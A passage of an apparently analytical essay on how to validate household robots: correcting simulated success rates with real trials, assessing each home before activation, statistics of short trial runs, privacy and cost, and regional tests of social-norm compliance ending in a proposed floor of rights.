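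Weights also can't replace missing data. If the collection contains no free-standing rings, the algorithm has no examples of them to give more weight to. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared training sets of equal size. A set drawn from a tenth of the available settings led to an average score of 0.33 on four tasks, compared with 0.46 for a set drawn from all of them. A maker whose robot fails in one group of homes would probably do better to collect demonstrations there first and adjust the weights afterwards.

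### Simulated trials as evidence

Simulation is a tempting way to reach thousands of trials per group, but a simulator's success rate may be wrong. Badithela and colleagues use a small number of real trials to correct it. They run each real trial in simulation too, with a digital copy of the object in the same position, and then run many more simulations. Their simplest estimate is

real success rate ≈ average of the extra simulations + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

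In an invented example, a robot succeeds in 90 per cent of 2,000 simulated trials. In 60 paired trials, it succeeds 88 per cent of the time in simulation and 80 per cent in reality. The simulator therefore overestimates success by 8 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 82 per cent. The confidence interval includes the uncertainty in that correction, so a poor simulator produces a wide interval instead of a misleadingly narrow one.

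The team tested this with a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For a program trained to pick up a tomato, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulated ones, the method narrowed the confidence interval from 18.7 to 16 points. By the team's measure, doing this without simulation would have taken over 25 per cent more real trials. For a version of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, the saving in real trials was about 20 per cent when the correlation was 0.59. With a different set of starting positions, the correlation was about −0.05 and simulation saved no real trials.

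A saving of a quarter would be welcome, but these experiments measured average scores, including partial credit, and not rare failures. If the robot never drops a pan in the paired trials, they can't show whether the simulator predicts drops. The team also didn't test whether simulation works equally well for different kinds of home. It probably works worst for unusual homes, because someone has to build digital copies of their appliances and bedding. For example, all 2,100 homes in the simulator by ElMallah and colleagues come from Swiss apartment plans. That simulator also moves its robots without simulating their low-level control, so it is poorly suited to testing whether a pan will slip or a ring will slide.

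A maker that wants to count simulated trials towards a threshold should therefore have to show that they predict real ones in the group concerned. Showing this could take more real trials than it saves. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that telling apart two correlations between simulated and real results takes several hundred pairs of trials. For a 1 per cent limit, checking the simulator in homes with gas rings could take as many real trials as the 299 needed to test the robot there directly.

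## Checking the home before the robot is switched on

A robot can meet the threshold in every group of homes that testers defined and still arrive in a home that fits none of them. An installation-time assessment checks one particular home before the robot may run there or before the maker unlocks some of its functions. No maker of household robots appears to require one yet. Engineers have built many of the tools such an assessment would need, but have tried them mostly in simulation and on laboratory benches.

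### The steps of an assessment

An assessment could have five steps:

1. The owner answers questions about things that a visitor might not see, such as who lives in the home, who sleeps where, which relatives come to stay and whether anyone falls easily.
2. The owner or an assessor films each room that the robot would enter. Software turns the video into a three-dimensional map, measures doorways and steps, and lists the appliances.
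3. Software compares the answers and measurements with the robot's ODD and marks each condition as inside, outside or unknown.
4. The robot tries a set of chores in the family's own rooms, with the family's own things, while an assessor stands ready to stop it.
5. The assessor activates the robot fully, activates it for some chores only, or refuses.

The first three steps can take place before delivery, so that a family who can't qualify doesn't have to send back a 30-kilogram machine. An unknown condition should count as outside the ODD until someone has checked it. In the sample specification for carrying a pan, neither the robot nor the owner could determine the state of the gas hose, but an assessor with a torch probably could in a few minutes.

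Suppose the family with the free-standing gas ring orders the Californian robot. The declaration shows that they sleep in the room where they cook, and the scan detects the ring, so cooking is outside the ODD. The bedding also rules out tidying the floor. Folding clothes is within the ODD, and in the trial the robot folds 19 of 20 garments properly. The assessor unlocks only folding at the table. The family may reasonably decide that this isn't worth $499 a month.

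The approval should lapse when the family moves, renovates or has a smaller change to something they declared, such as a new cooker or a baby. A robot that stores a map can detect that a wall is missing, but it relies on the owner to report that a grandmother has started using a walking frame. A large software update may also require new trials.

### Trying the chores in a copy of the home

The video from the scan could also be used to build a simulator. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns a two-to-five-minute video of a scene into a simulated copy, typically within half an hour on one graphics card. It represents the surfaces as many small coloured discs and adjusts them until the simulated view matches the video. It then derives solid shapes so that the simulated robot can bump into things. A generative model makes movable objects from a few photographs. The team tested several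 robot control programs in real scenes and in the copies, and the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.9.

This result is of limited use for a home assessment. The correlation shows that the simulator can be used to rank control programs, but an assessor has only one program and needs to know whether it works well enough in this home. A simulator that overestimated every program's success by 15 points would have a perfect correlation and would still lead an assessor to approve unsuitable homes. The scanned background also stays still in the simulation, so a gas ring scanned as part of the worktop could never slide.

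The assessor could correct the simulated success rate with real trials, using the method of Badithela and colleagues. But if real and simulated outcomes differed in 4 of 20 paired trials, the correction would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

### Scoring how unfamiliar a home is

When a robot first arrives in a home, there is no record of it succeeding or failing there. Several methods try to predict its performance without one, using its camera images and how its neural network responds.

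Novelty detection measures how unlike the training data a scene is. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a method that uses two small networks. Both receive an embedding, the robot network's numerical summary of a scene. One network has random settings that never change, and engineers train the other to match its output on scenes from successful runs. The two outputs differ more on unfamiliar scenes, so the difference serves as a novelty score.

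Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, calculate a score directly. Let *z* be the embedding of the new scene and *Z* the embeddings of the training scenes. The similarity *k* between two scenes is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they grow apart. The score is

*u*(*z*) = 1 − *k*(*z*, *Z*) (*K* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *k*(*Z*, *z*),

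where *K* contains the similarities between the training scenes, *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The score is close to 1 for a scene unlike anything in the training data and close to 0 for one that the data cover well.

The team tested this on ten simulated household tasks. Tasks with lower novelty scores had higher success rates, with a rank correlation of about 0.75 in magnitude, but counting the demonstrations of each task gave a stronger correlation of 0.82. The novelty score was much weaker at comparing different starting arrangements of the same task. The better of two versions scored 0.61 at telling failures from successes, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This was partly due to chance, as 44 per cent of the variation in outcomes at that stage was between repeated runs from the same starting position. When the team made larger changes, such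 as blacking out the wrist camera or rewording the instruction, the 0.61 rose to 0.79.

A score like this might show that a robot has never encountered a free-standing cooking ring, but it probably wouldn't show which of two kitchens with built-in hobs will give it more trouble.

Unfamiliar conditions can also be harmless. Among the changes that the score detected almost perfectly, some lowered the robot's success rate by less than 20 points and others made it fail completely. Some changes to the scene that the score detected only moderately well lowered the success rate by about 40 points. The check might therefore reject a home with purple cupboards and pass one with a loose burner. Keller and colleagues also calculated separate scores for each camera and for the instruction. An assessor might use these to decide whether to move a lamp or rephrase a request, though they have not tested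 that use.

### Estimating a success rate from pictures

An assessor would prefer a predicted success rate to a novelty score. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) estimate one for image classifiers in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They use pictures with known answers to set a confidence cut-off, so that the share of answers above it equals the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier is right 90 per cent of the time, 90 per cent of its answers are above the cut-off. If only 75 per cent are above the same cut-off on pictures from a new place, the estimated accuracy there is 75 per cent. They also prove that no method of this kind can work in general without assumptions about how the new pictures differ from the old.

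*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) applied a similar idea to a robot arm that picked up objects from a table. The arm succeeded about 65 per cent of the time in ordinary conditions, so the researchers set a novelty threshold that flagged about 35 per cent of the starting images from those conditions. They predicted that the arm's success rate in a new condition would equal the share of starting images there that were not flagged.

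More than 500 real trials tested the predictions, using two control programs and twelve changes to the scene. For one program, changing the table's height cut the success rate from about 65 to about 10 per cent, while a person standing nearby made little difference. The method correctly predicted that the height would matter far more. This is encouraging for home assessments, because worktops differ in height and few people would have guessed this difference in effect.

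The predicted rates were less precise. With images that an AI model had edited to show each change, the average error was 10 percentage points for one program and 19 for the other. With real images, which an installer would have, it was 20 and 21 points, perhaps partly because there were only about 20 images per condition. If a home's estimate were 80 per cent, an error of 20 points would mean a true rate of 60 or 100 per cent. Majumdar and colleagues add that the method can't detect changes that the cameras don't show, such as a change in an object's weight. It would miss the difference between an empty pot and a full one if both had their lids on.

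### Comparing two models

Another clue is how often several networks trained on the same data give the same answer in a new place. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that, for many image classifiers, agreement in the new place plotted against agreement in the old one follows a straight line, and that accuracy follows nearly the same line. Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90 per cent of old pictures and 80 per cent of new ones, and another pair on 80 and 65 per cent. The line through those two points predicts that a network with 88 per cent accuracy on the old pictures will have 77 per cent on the new ones. The pattern held across many datasets, but the paper doesn't claim that it is universal.

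In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) compare the movements that two copies of a robot's model would make at each moment. They tested this in simulation and on a real arm that stacked bowls and put a toy brick in a drawer, with unfamiliar objects such as fruit in the background. They set the alarm level for each real task from ten successful runs, so the method needs some known successes but no examples of failure.

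Its balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of failures it caught and the share of successful runs it cleared, averaged 72 per cent across all the tests. It cleared 81 per cent of successful runs, compared with 58 and 54 per cent for two novelty detectors, so harmless novelty set it off less often. The 72 and 81 per cent figures imply that it caught about 63 per cent of failures.

Agreement between two models is weak evidence that they are right if both may have learned the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that almost all pairs of language models agreed more often than chance when both were wrong, and that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Two robot models trained on the same Californian videos could both classify bedding with someone in it as laundry, and comparing their answers would not reveal the error.

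A version that needs less computation uses one model and checks whether small changes to the camera image alter the movements it outputs. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) found in simulation that this was no better than chance at identifying the moments before a failure. A monitor that read the model's internal activity did much better, scoring 0.972 where 1 is perfect. But it had been built from runs with the same starting positions and the same black rectangle over part of the image. When the image was shifted instead, the score fell to 0.689. The monitor also averaged 3.32 warnings per run when the image was undisturbed, so an assessor would soon learn to ignore it.

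Alarm levels set elsewhere are also least reliable in unusual homes. According to *SAFECAST* (2026), failure detectors calibrated only in the original conditions can warn too late, or not at all, when conditions differ. Adding deliberately altered scenes to the training and calibration data made the warnings more reliable.

On this evidence, an assessor could use these scores to choose which rooms and chores to test first, but none of the scores is accurate enough to justify approving or refusing a home without real trials.

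### What twenty trial chores can show

Suppose a home passes if the robot completes at least 18 of 20 trial chores. If its true success rate there is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(20, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 18, 19 and 20,

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* trials succeed. The table compares this rule with a more lenient one and with a longer test.

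| True success rate in the home | Passes with 18 of 20 | Passes with 16 of 20 | Passes with 33 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 68% | 96% | 96% |
| 80% | 21% | 63% | 44% |
| 70% | 3.5% | 24% | 5.5% |

The 18-of-20 rule excludes nearly all the homes where the robot succeeds 70 per cent of the time, but also about a third of those where it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. In an invented example of 1,000 homes, with 800 at 90 per cent and the rest at 70, the rule would exclude about 260 of the better homes and admit about seven of the worse ones. Letting homes that fail repeat the test once would raise the pass rates to about 90 per cent for the better homes and 7 per cent for the worse ones, which seems a fair trade-off for a chore like folding. Doubling the number of trials to 40 does slightly better, but would take almost seven hours at ten minutes per trial.

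Testers could learn more from a short visit by scoring how far each attempt progresses, instead of only whether it succeeds. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a comparison of robots in which this kind of scoring established a performance gap in 18 trials, while pass-or-fail scoring needed 80. However, 20 attempts on one morning, after the family has tidied up, mostly show how the robot performs under those conditions. Spreading the trials over the first few weeks would be more informative, if someone could supervise them all.

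Twenty trials are far too few to test for rare injuries. A robot that scalds someone in one chore in 1,000 has a 2 per cent chance of doing so during the test. At one in 100,000, the chance is 0.02 per cent. If all 20 trials pass without an injury, the tester can rule out only injury rates above about 14 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The robot could still hurt someone in one chore in eight, which at five chores a day is about once every day and a half.

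More trials in the same home can't solve this, because a household doing five chores a day would take 55 years to complete 100,000. But an assessor can still reduce the danger by finding its causes during the visit. For example, an assessor who sees a cracked gas hose can tell without any trials that the robot shouldn't cook there.

### Sites that people already inspect

Factories and warehouses have long treated the site as part of the safety problem. *Industrial trucks* (ISO 3691-4, 2023) covers driverless trucks that carry goods. ISO notes in the scope that the condition of the operating zone significantly affects safety, and an annex specifies how to prepare the zone to eliminate hazards. The standard gives no requirements for the extra hazards of trucks meant for public zones. A draft revision is under way (ISO, 2026).

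The American R15.08 standards for industrial mobile robots divide the work among those who make, integrate and use the robots. Under Part 1 (ANSI, 2020), the manufacturer designs the robot for a "specified operating environment" and documents that environment. Part 2, according to A3, covers integrating and configuring robots at a particular site. Part 3, which A3 (2026) published in April, is for the company that uses the robots. It emphasises risk assessment and managing changes to the robots' work and to the "current operating environment". The specified environment corresponds closely to a household robot's ODD, and the current environment to its operational domain.

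This is hard to copy for homes because someone has to carry out the user's duties. ANSI describes Part 1 as applying to industrial environments where people have been trained to interact safely with the robots. A warehouse can train its staff, keep visitors out and make a manager responsible for reporting changes such as a new shelf. Homes may have toddlers, who are too young for such training, and few owners will write a risk assessment for a new rug. A maker or installer would have to take on most of these duties.

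Home dialysis is a closer precedent, because it also takes place in a home, where people may be frail. Before a patient starts haemodialysis at home, clinics commonly check the water supply, drainage, electricity and storage space, and train the patient or a helper. The clinic also remains responsible for the patient afterwards, whereas a robot installer might never return. But plumbing and wiring stay the same for years, while people and clutter move around, so a single visit is much less informative for a robot's assessor than for a clinic.

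### What makers do now

Some makers already collect much of what an assessment would need. WFTV reports that Sunday Robotics has trained its robots on three-dimensional scans of more than 500 homes and over 10,000 hours of navigation data, and that it keeps a map of the home available while the robot works. Alper Canberk, a research director there, says robots that seem capable in familiar places can struggle in a new home with a different layout. The map is meant to help the robot find the dishwasher, and WFTV doesn't mention the company using it to decide whether a home is suitable.

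NEO's owner can forbid it to enter certain rooms, which is a form of partial activation, but nobody checks whether the remaining rooms are safe. Smartmania points out that this also limits what NEO can do, since it can't clean a bathroom it isn't allowed to enter.

Suppliers of commercial robots often visit a customer's site and configure the robot there before it works alone. A restaurant that runs a robot for two shifts a day can recover the cost of the visit much faster than a family can.

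### Privacy, cost and who pays the assessor

A scan of every room records medicines, unopened letters and where the children sleep. 1X promises to blur faces during remote sessions, but that would leave the letters readable. A maker could reply that comparing the home with the ODD requires only a short list of facts, such as a 78-centimetre doorway and a free-standing ring. A phone or the robot itself could extract the list and delete the video. Keller and colleagues' novelty score also suits this arrangement because it uses embeddings that the robot already computes.

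The reply is good, but without the video, an outside expert can't check a disputed refusal, and nobody can build a simulated copy of the home. The scan adds fairly little to what a family has accepted if they get the robot, since the robot's cameras will be in the house every day anyway. Families that the assessor refuses have the strongest claim to have the scan deleted, because they handed it over and got no robot.

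Suppose a visit takes a day and costs $400 (an invented figure). That is 2 per cent of NEO's purchase price. 1X's factory can supply 10,000 homes a year, and about 45 full-time assessors could visit that many. The cost would be much harder to bear for a household that hires a robot from Tau, since $400 would pay for more than 13 hours of cleaning. Visits would cost more in the countryside, where an assessor may spend longer driving than testing. For a robot that only folds clothes, an online declaration and a few remote trials might be enough.

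An installer paid by the seller has a reason to pass every home. The installer could tidy the floor before the trials, which made a large difference to OK-Robot's results in New York, or stop counting after a good run. Paying an independent assessor would help, as would sending a second assessor to a random sample of homes. Pass rates can also help detect cheating. If the robot's true success rate were 90 per cent in each of 100 homes, an honest installer using the 18-of-20 rule would pass about 68 of them, so 98 passes would be suspicious.

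### People who did not agree, and homes that change

A household robot often affects people other than its buyer. A flatmate may object to the scan, a landlord may refuse to replace the gas hose, and a live-in carer may feel unable to say no to an employer. The assessor could ask each adult resident for consent separately and leave a reluctant flatmate's room out of both the scan and the robot's permitted area. Because visitors can't consent in advance and small children can't consent at all, the robot also has to be safe around people who haven't agreed to its presence. A light or a notice at the door could at least tell guests that a robot is working, but the trials should still include an adult who plays an unexpected guest and doesn't know what the robot will do next.

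The most serious objection to the assessment is that homes change every day. Its defenders can reply that walls and cookers stay put for years, residents change over months, and clutter changes by the hour. A visit can therefore cover the conditions that change slowly, while the robot checks the floor and the people nearby before each chore. This division is sensible, but it relies on the robot to notice someone asleep under bedding, which a person would be better able to do.

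Slower changes also add up. Suppose each approved home has a 1 per cent chance each week of a lasting change that takes it outside the ODD, such as a new cooker or a resident becoming frail. After a year, 41 per cent of homes would have had such a change. With yearly visits, about 22 per cent of homes on average would be running on an out-of-date approval. Visits every three months would cut this to about 6 per cent, but few families would accept four visits a year. The robot would have to do most of the rechecking between visits, using detectors like the one tested by Römer and colleagues, which missed more than a third of failures.

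## Testing whether a robot respects local social norms

The Californian robot could do its chores safely and still offend the family with the gas ring. To catch this, regional validation would have to test social-norm compliance separately from physical safety. A robot complies when it behaves in ways the people present consider proper. People may hold the robot to a high standard because, according to Liu and colleagues, they assume that a machine shaped like a person has some understanding of social situations, and they may lose trust in it when it turns out to have none.

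### Injury and disrespect

Some breaches of local custom can injure people and others can't. The examples below are invented, but each could plausibly happen in a home.

| Conduct | A breach that could injure someone | A breach of respect alone |
|---|---|---|
| Entering rooms | Startling someone who is getting out of the bath | Entering a prayer room without asking |
| Approaching people | Coming up behind a man with a walking frame | Standing too close to a guest |
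| Religious objects | Knocking over a lit oil lamp at a shrine | Putting a holy book on the floor |
| Food | Using a knife that has touched nuts for someone with an allergy | Cooking vegetables in a pan used for meat |
| Clothing | Pulling at a scarf that someone is wearing | Folding a woman's underwear in front of visitors |
| Elders | Carrying on after a grandmother says stop | Serving the children before her |
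| Reporting what it sees | Telling nobody that she has fallen | Telling a guest about an unpaid bill |

Breaches in the middle column should count as dangerous events, with the same limits as dropped pans. Local knowledge still helps testers find them, because someone who has never seen an oil lamp at a household shrine won't put one in the test room. When a breach is only disrespectful, people from the region also have to judge whether the robot did anything wrong.

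A robot can also cause harm by what it tells people, such as telling a violent husband where his wife has gone. An injury count wouldn't reliably catch this because the robot touched no one, and neither would a survey of manners, because the husband may think the robot behaved perfectly.

### What models choose when values conflict

*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) presents 8,707 pictures of household scenes in which a robot must choose between actions that serve different human values. In one example, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching and crying. The robot could mop the floor to prevent a fall or try to comfort her.

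The team sampled people from the World Values Survey, which covers 64 countries. One was a 53-year-old married woman in Libya living with a parent-in-law. A language model received each person's country, age, household size, health and work, along with a room and a time of day, and wrote a scene to match. It then wrote 17 possible actions for the robot, each meant to serve a value such as privacy, dignity or efficiency, and described how each person affected would react. A model used these reactions to identify which value each action prioritized. An image generator drew the scene from the robot's viewpoint.

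Another model filtered out implausible material at each stage. Finally, one author spent about 30 hours checking the remaining 10,073 pictures and removed 1,366.

The scenes therefore vary by country, but the same group of people judges all of them. A scene set in Libya contains a language model's idea of a Libyan home and of what its residents would object to. Han and colleagues report no human checks besides their own and give no results by country.

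They tested ten vision-language models used in robotics, including versions of Qwen, InternVL and Cosmos-Reason. Most were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. To summarise the choices, the team estimated a weight *w* for each value, such that a model prefers an action serving value *i* to one serving value *j* with probability

*wᵢ* / (*wᵢ* + *wⱼ*).

If safety had a weight of 3 and privacy a weight of 1 (invented figures), the model would choose the safer action over the more private one three times in four. In the real results, the weights tended to be high for safety and fitting in with people's behaviour, and low for privacy.

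The team then told the models which value to put first. The models chose a suitable action 65 to 80 per cent of the time when they already favoured that value in the scene, but only 13 to 25 per cent of the time when they did not. Choosing at random would have scored about 20 per cent, and six of the ten models did worse than that. An owner who told a robot running one of these models to put privacy first might notice little change.

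Training on part of the collection raised one small Qwen model's score in the conflicting cases from 18 to 78 per cent on unseen scenes. All these figures measure multiple-choice answers, and no robot carried out any action in the tests.

### Whether models know local norms and act on them

For *NormViz*, Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2026) recruited 212 raters in 16 countries to label pictures of behaviour as appropriate, inappropriate or neutral in their own country. The pictures in each of the 3,272 pairs that passed checking differ in a culturally relevant detail. One pair shows a gift plate in Japan, decorated with four fish in one picture and three in the other. Four is offensive because the Japanese word for it sounds like the word for death.

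A model scores only if it labels both pictures in a pair correctly, which random guessing would achieve about 11 per cent of the time. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 25.3 per cent, and GPT-5.2 scored 22.7 per cent. Results were worst for sub-Saharan Africa, southern Asia and South-East Asia. The leading models were also much better at recognising conduct that local people approve of than conduct that offends them, although recognising offensive conduct is more important for a robot that should avoid giving offence.

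GPT-5.2's score doubled to 45.3 per cent when it was given written descriptions instead of pictures. Part of the problem was therefore seeing the relevant detail, but the model still got more than half the pairs wrong when the detail was spelled out. Newer models may do better. Training on 64,000 generated pictures raised one small model's average score from 14.9 to 27.7 per cent, but its score for Argentina fell by 11.5 points. A regulator who saw only the average would miss that drop.

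A household robot also has to follow social norms while doing other tasks. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, tested this in 550 simulated scenes where a robot could reach an ordinary goal with or without breaking a norm. The planners were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. With no hint about norms, they reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but respected the norm in only 24.7 per cent. When the team stated the rule, compliance rose to 63.8 per cent. For keeping out of private rooms, compliance rose from 0.7 to 71.3 per cent.

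Giving Gemini 3 Pro five general norms from a database barely changed its compliance, which rose from 21.6 to 24.5 per cent. Describing the relevant facts in the scene, without mentioning any rule, raised it to 67.1 per cent. The planner's main difficulty seems to have been identifying those facts. This is encouraging for a check at installation, since a family can easily tell the robot that the curtain marks off the grandmother's sleeping area.

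Zhao and colleagues scored written plans, but a real robot could still carry out a polite plan clumsily. They also warn that the norms they used are not culturally universal. Still pictures and short plans also leave out tone of voice. *VideoNorms* (2025) includes speech and gestures but covers only two cultures.

### Experiments with people and robots

Some experiments have compared how close people from different cultures stand to a robot. In *Investigating the Influence of Culture on Proxemic Behaviors for Humanoid Robots*, Eresha, Häring and colleagues (2013) asked 12 Arab and 12 German participants to imagine a conversation with two Nao robots, each 56 centimetres tall, and to stand where they felt comfortable. On average, the Arab participants stood 66 centimetres from the robots and the Germans stood 86 centimetres away.

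That gap is about 0.85 standard deviations, which psychologists would call large, but it is uncertain because there were so few participants. If each person counts as one measurement, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost nothing to about 40 centimetres. If the distances followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen German would stand closer than a randomly chosen Arab participant in about 27 per cent of pairings, so a robot that chose its distance by nationality would often choose the wrong distance for an individual.

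The robots neither moved nor spoke, so this experiment measured how people behaved around them. In a follow-up, the robots walked up to people and stopped at either 65 or 85 centimetres. The results were inconclusive, but people may have preferred the distance typical of their own group.

Customs between people are an unreliable guide to what they want from a robot. Eresha and colleagues cite a distance of about 24 centimetres for two Arabs in conversation, yet their Arab participants stood almost three times as far from the robots. In *Making Appearances*, Joosse, Lohse and colleagues likewise expect that norms for approaching people will not transfer directly to robots. A test panel should therefore watch a robot as well as answer questions about manners. Ideally the panel would watch the model on sale, because people may want more space from a machine three times as tall as Nao.

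Other results on distance norms are mixed. In *Let me show you your new home* (Petrak et al., 2019), 16 people in virtual reality introduced two artificial agents to a home, and the results favoured the agent that followed norms about distance. *Preferred Distance in Human–Drone Interaction* reports that a review of human-robot distance studies found many inconsistencies and no stable pattern.

There is less evidence on politeness and touch. Eresha's team describe an experiment in which Chinese participants found a robot more likeable and trustworthy when it spoke indirectly, while German participants were less likely to accept its recommendations. *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports similar results for 219 Chinese and 180 American participants in online experiments on how close people feel to a robot that behaves like a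 human. The review *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction* notes that touch customs vary between cultures, but that it is unclear when culture affects whether people accept a robot.

*Understanding Cultural Preferences for Social Robots* (2021) surveyed 794 people in Germany, Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia and found that preferences also differed among countries with similar cultures.

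No published study appears to have tested the same general-purpose household robot in homes in several countries and had local people judge its conduct. Models clearly miss many norms, but nobody knows how often a commercial robot would offend a family, or whether it would do so more often abroad.

### A test protocol

A regional test of conduct could borrow the paired scenes from *NormViz* and the ordinary errands from *NormAct*, and add a physical robot:

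1. People from the region write the scenarios. The writers should include domestic workers, tenants, older people and members of religious minorities. Each scenario contains an ordinary request, a visible clue that a norm applies, and at least one way to finish the chore without breaking the norm.
2. For each scenario, they write a twin in which the norm doesn't apply. Otherwise, a robot could pass by asking permission before every movement.
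3. Local raters decide privately what would be proper, before they see the robot.
4. The robot carries out each request several times in a furnished room. Other local raters watch recordings without knowing which company made it.
5. Testers repeat the failed scenarios after describing the relevant facts to the robot, and again after stating the rule.

The fifth step shows which repair is needed. If the robot behaves well once it has the facts, an installer can ask the family for them. If it still breaks a rule that someone just stated, no household setting will help, so the maker has to retrain it.

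Raters need to agree before their view can count as a norm, and a bare majority of three is weak evidence of agreement. Three people choosing at random among three labels would produce a majority 78 per cent of the time. *NormViz* used three raters for each pair, though they had to pass a qualifying test and the pairs had to pass other checks. Random guessing would meet a threshold of 12 out of 15 raters in fewer than one scenario in 1,000.

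Testers should also correct for agreement that would occur by chance. If *A* is the share of cases in which two raters agree and *C* is the share expected by chance, a common measure is

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

Suppose two raters agree on 80 per cent of recordings, and each calls 80 per cent of the recordings proper. They would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent, by chance alone. That makes κ about 0.38, so their agreement is much weaker than the 80 per cent figure suggests.

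Low agreement can mean that the raters were careless or that people in the region really do differ. An eight-to-seven split from a careful panel is useful evidence that they differ. When people differ, the robot should ask, or choose something the family can easily undo.

Where the raters agree, the threshold could be proper conduct in at least 90 per cent of trials, counting only trials in which the robot also finishes the chore. Otherwise, a robot could pass by staying in its charger.

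Minorities within the region need separate results, for the same reason that the worst-served group of homes does. Suppose 15 per cent of people in a region are vegetarian, and the robot cooks vegetables in a pan used for meat. If 95 per cent of non-vegetarians find this acceptable but only 20 per cent of vegetarians do, overall approval is 84 per cent. A random panel of 15 would include about two vegetarians, who could not outvote the rest. Testers would have to recruit a separate panel of vegetarians and publish its verdict beside the general one.

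### Clearing up after dinner

Suppose the family with the free-standing gas ring has just eaten, and the mother asks the Californian robot to clear the plates. Five plates are on the floor mat. A sixth, with two bananas on it, is on a low shelf in front of a religious picture. The grandmother is lying on her bedding between the mat and the sink, and the robot's wheels are dusty from the yard.

In this example, which uses invented results, a local panel of 15 people considers how a robot should behave in a household scene. Fourteen say the bananas are an offering and the robot must leave them alone. Thirteen say its wheels must not touch the bedding. Eight think it should greet the grandmother as it passes, while seven think it should let her rest. The first two views count as norms, but whether to greet the grandmother is contested.

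In 20 attempts, the robot clears all five plates 18 times, so it would score 90 per cent on a test that counted only finished chores. But it takes the bananas from the offering in seven attempts. Even if it cleared the plates in the other 13, it would score at most 65 per cent on a test that also required it to leave the offering alone, and it would fail. It also rolls over the edge of the bedding twice. Testers count both runs as dangerous events, however the panel judges dusty wheels, because the grandmother's hand could have been there. In a real test, a dummy would take her place.

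The testers then tell the robot that the food in front of the picture is an offering, and it takes the bananas in one of 20 attempts. An installer could therefore solve most of this problem by asking one question about shrines. Describing the bedding may not help in the same way if the robot misjudges the width of its own base.

A failure like the one with the bananas probably shouldn't keep a robot out of a country. The family can correct it in a sentence, and requiring perfect manners before sale would add another cost that sales in small markets can't recover. The maker could instead publish the results and change the default. The failure with the bedding should block sales until the maker fixes it.

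### Regional defaults

A household robot needs default behaviour for its first evening, before the family has told it anything. A questionnaire covering 200 customs would be accurate, but few people would finish it. If people in 85 per cent of a region's homes take their shoes off at the door, a robot that expects this by default will be right in most homes, and the other families can change the setting. *NormAct*'s results suggest that telling the robot a rule in advance would work much better than leaving it to infer the rule.

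Regional defaults can turn into stereotypes. The Conversation's *Why robots can be culturally insensitive*, an article by researchers in the field, warns against designing robots around crude generalisations and cites a survey that lists more than 300 definitions of culture. This risk is a good reason to base defaults on what local panels say about particular situations and to make them easy to change. It is a weaker reason to have no regional defaults, because the robot would then follow whatever habits it picked up from its training data, which may come from another region, such as California.

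A more serious objection is that the majority may endorse discrimination. Suppose 13 of 15 raters say that a cleaner from a lower caste should drink from a separate cup. Under the protocol, a robot that gave the cleaner one of the family's cups would fail, and its maker would have a reason to teach it to discriminate. The audit that compared language models for social robots with local moral preferences has a similar limitation, because matching those preferences closely is desirable only if the preferences are desirable.

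The protocol could include a vote by the people a custom is applied to. If cleaners reject being served from a separate cup, the practice would not become a default, however many employers approve of it. This helps, but some cleaners may have learned to accept the custom, or may fear losing work if they object. Private voting reduces that fear, but cleaners who have learned to accept the custom may still vote for it. Some defaults therefore have to be ruled out before any vote.

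### Household settings

Families know their own customs better than any panel. One household in Chennai may keep a shrine and the household next door may not. Settings let each family specify its customs and change them later, for example when a new baby makes the bedroom off limits in the afternoon. But settings work only if the robot obeys them, and most of the small models in *RobotValues* did no better than chance when the requested value conflicted with their default behavior.

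The larger problem is that "the household" usually means whoever bought the robot. In the family with the gas ring, the father may want the whole room tidied, the grandmother may want nobody to touch the shrine, and a teenage daughter may not want a machine handling her clothes. If the father paid and has the only login, the robot will treat his answers as the family's norms. He could also ask it to report who visits his wife while he is out, and a robot that obeyed him would then be working against her.

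Makers could divide the settings by who is affected. Each adult would control whether the robot may touch them, handle their clothes, enter their room or pass on information about them. The owner would control shared matters, such as when the robot vacuums. If two people disagreed about something personal, the robot would follow the more cautious preference.

This would give the daughter a say, but the robot would have to recognise her and her clothes to apply her settings, which means storing more data about her. In a one-room home, the settings of several cautious people could leave the robot almost nothing it is allowed to do. A controlling husband could stand over his wife while she fills in her settings. Children also complicate this, because a parent should probably make the choices for a four-year-old, but not all of them for a 16-year-old girl.

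### A floor of rights

Some protections could apply whatever the region prefers and whatever the owner chooses. A short list might be:

- The robot stops touching or approaching anyone who tells it to stop.
- It does not secretly report one adult's movements, visitors or conversations to another.
- It does not lock anyone in or keep them from leaving.
- It does not enter an occupied bathroom or bedroom against the person's wishes, except in an emergency.
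- It does not treat people as inferior because of their caste, sex, religion or disability.
- It calls for help when anyone in the home asks for it in an emergency.

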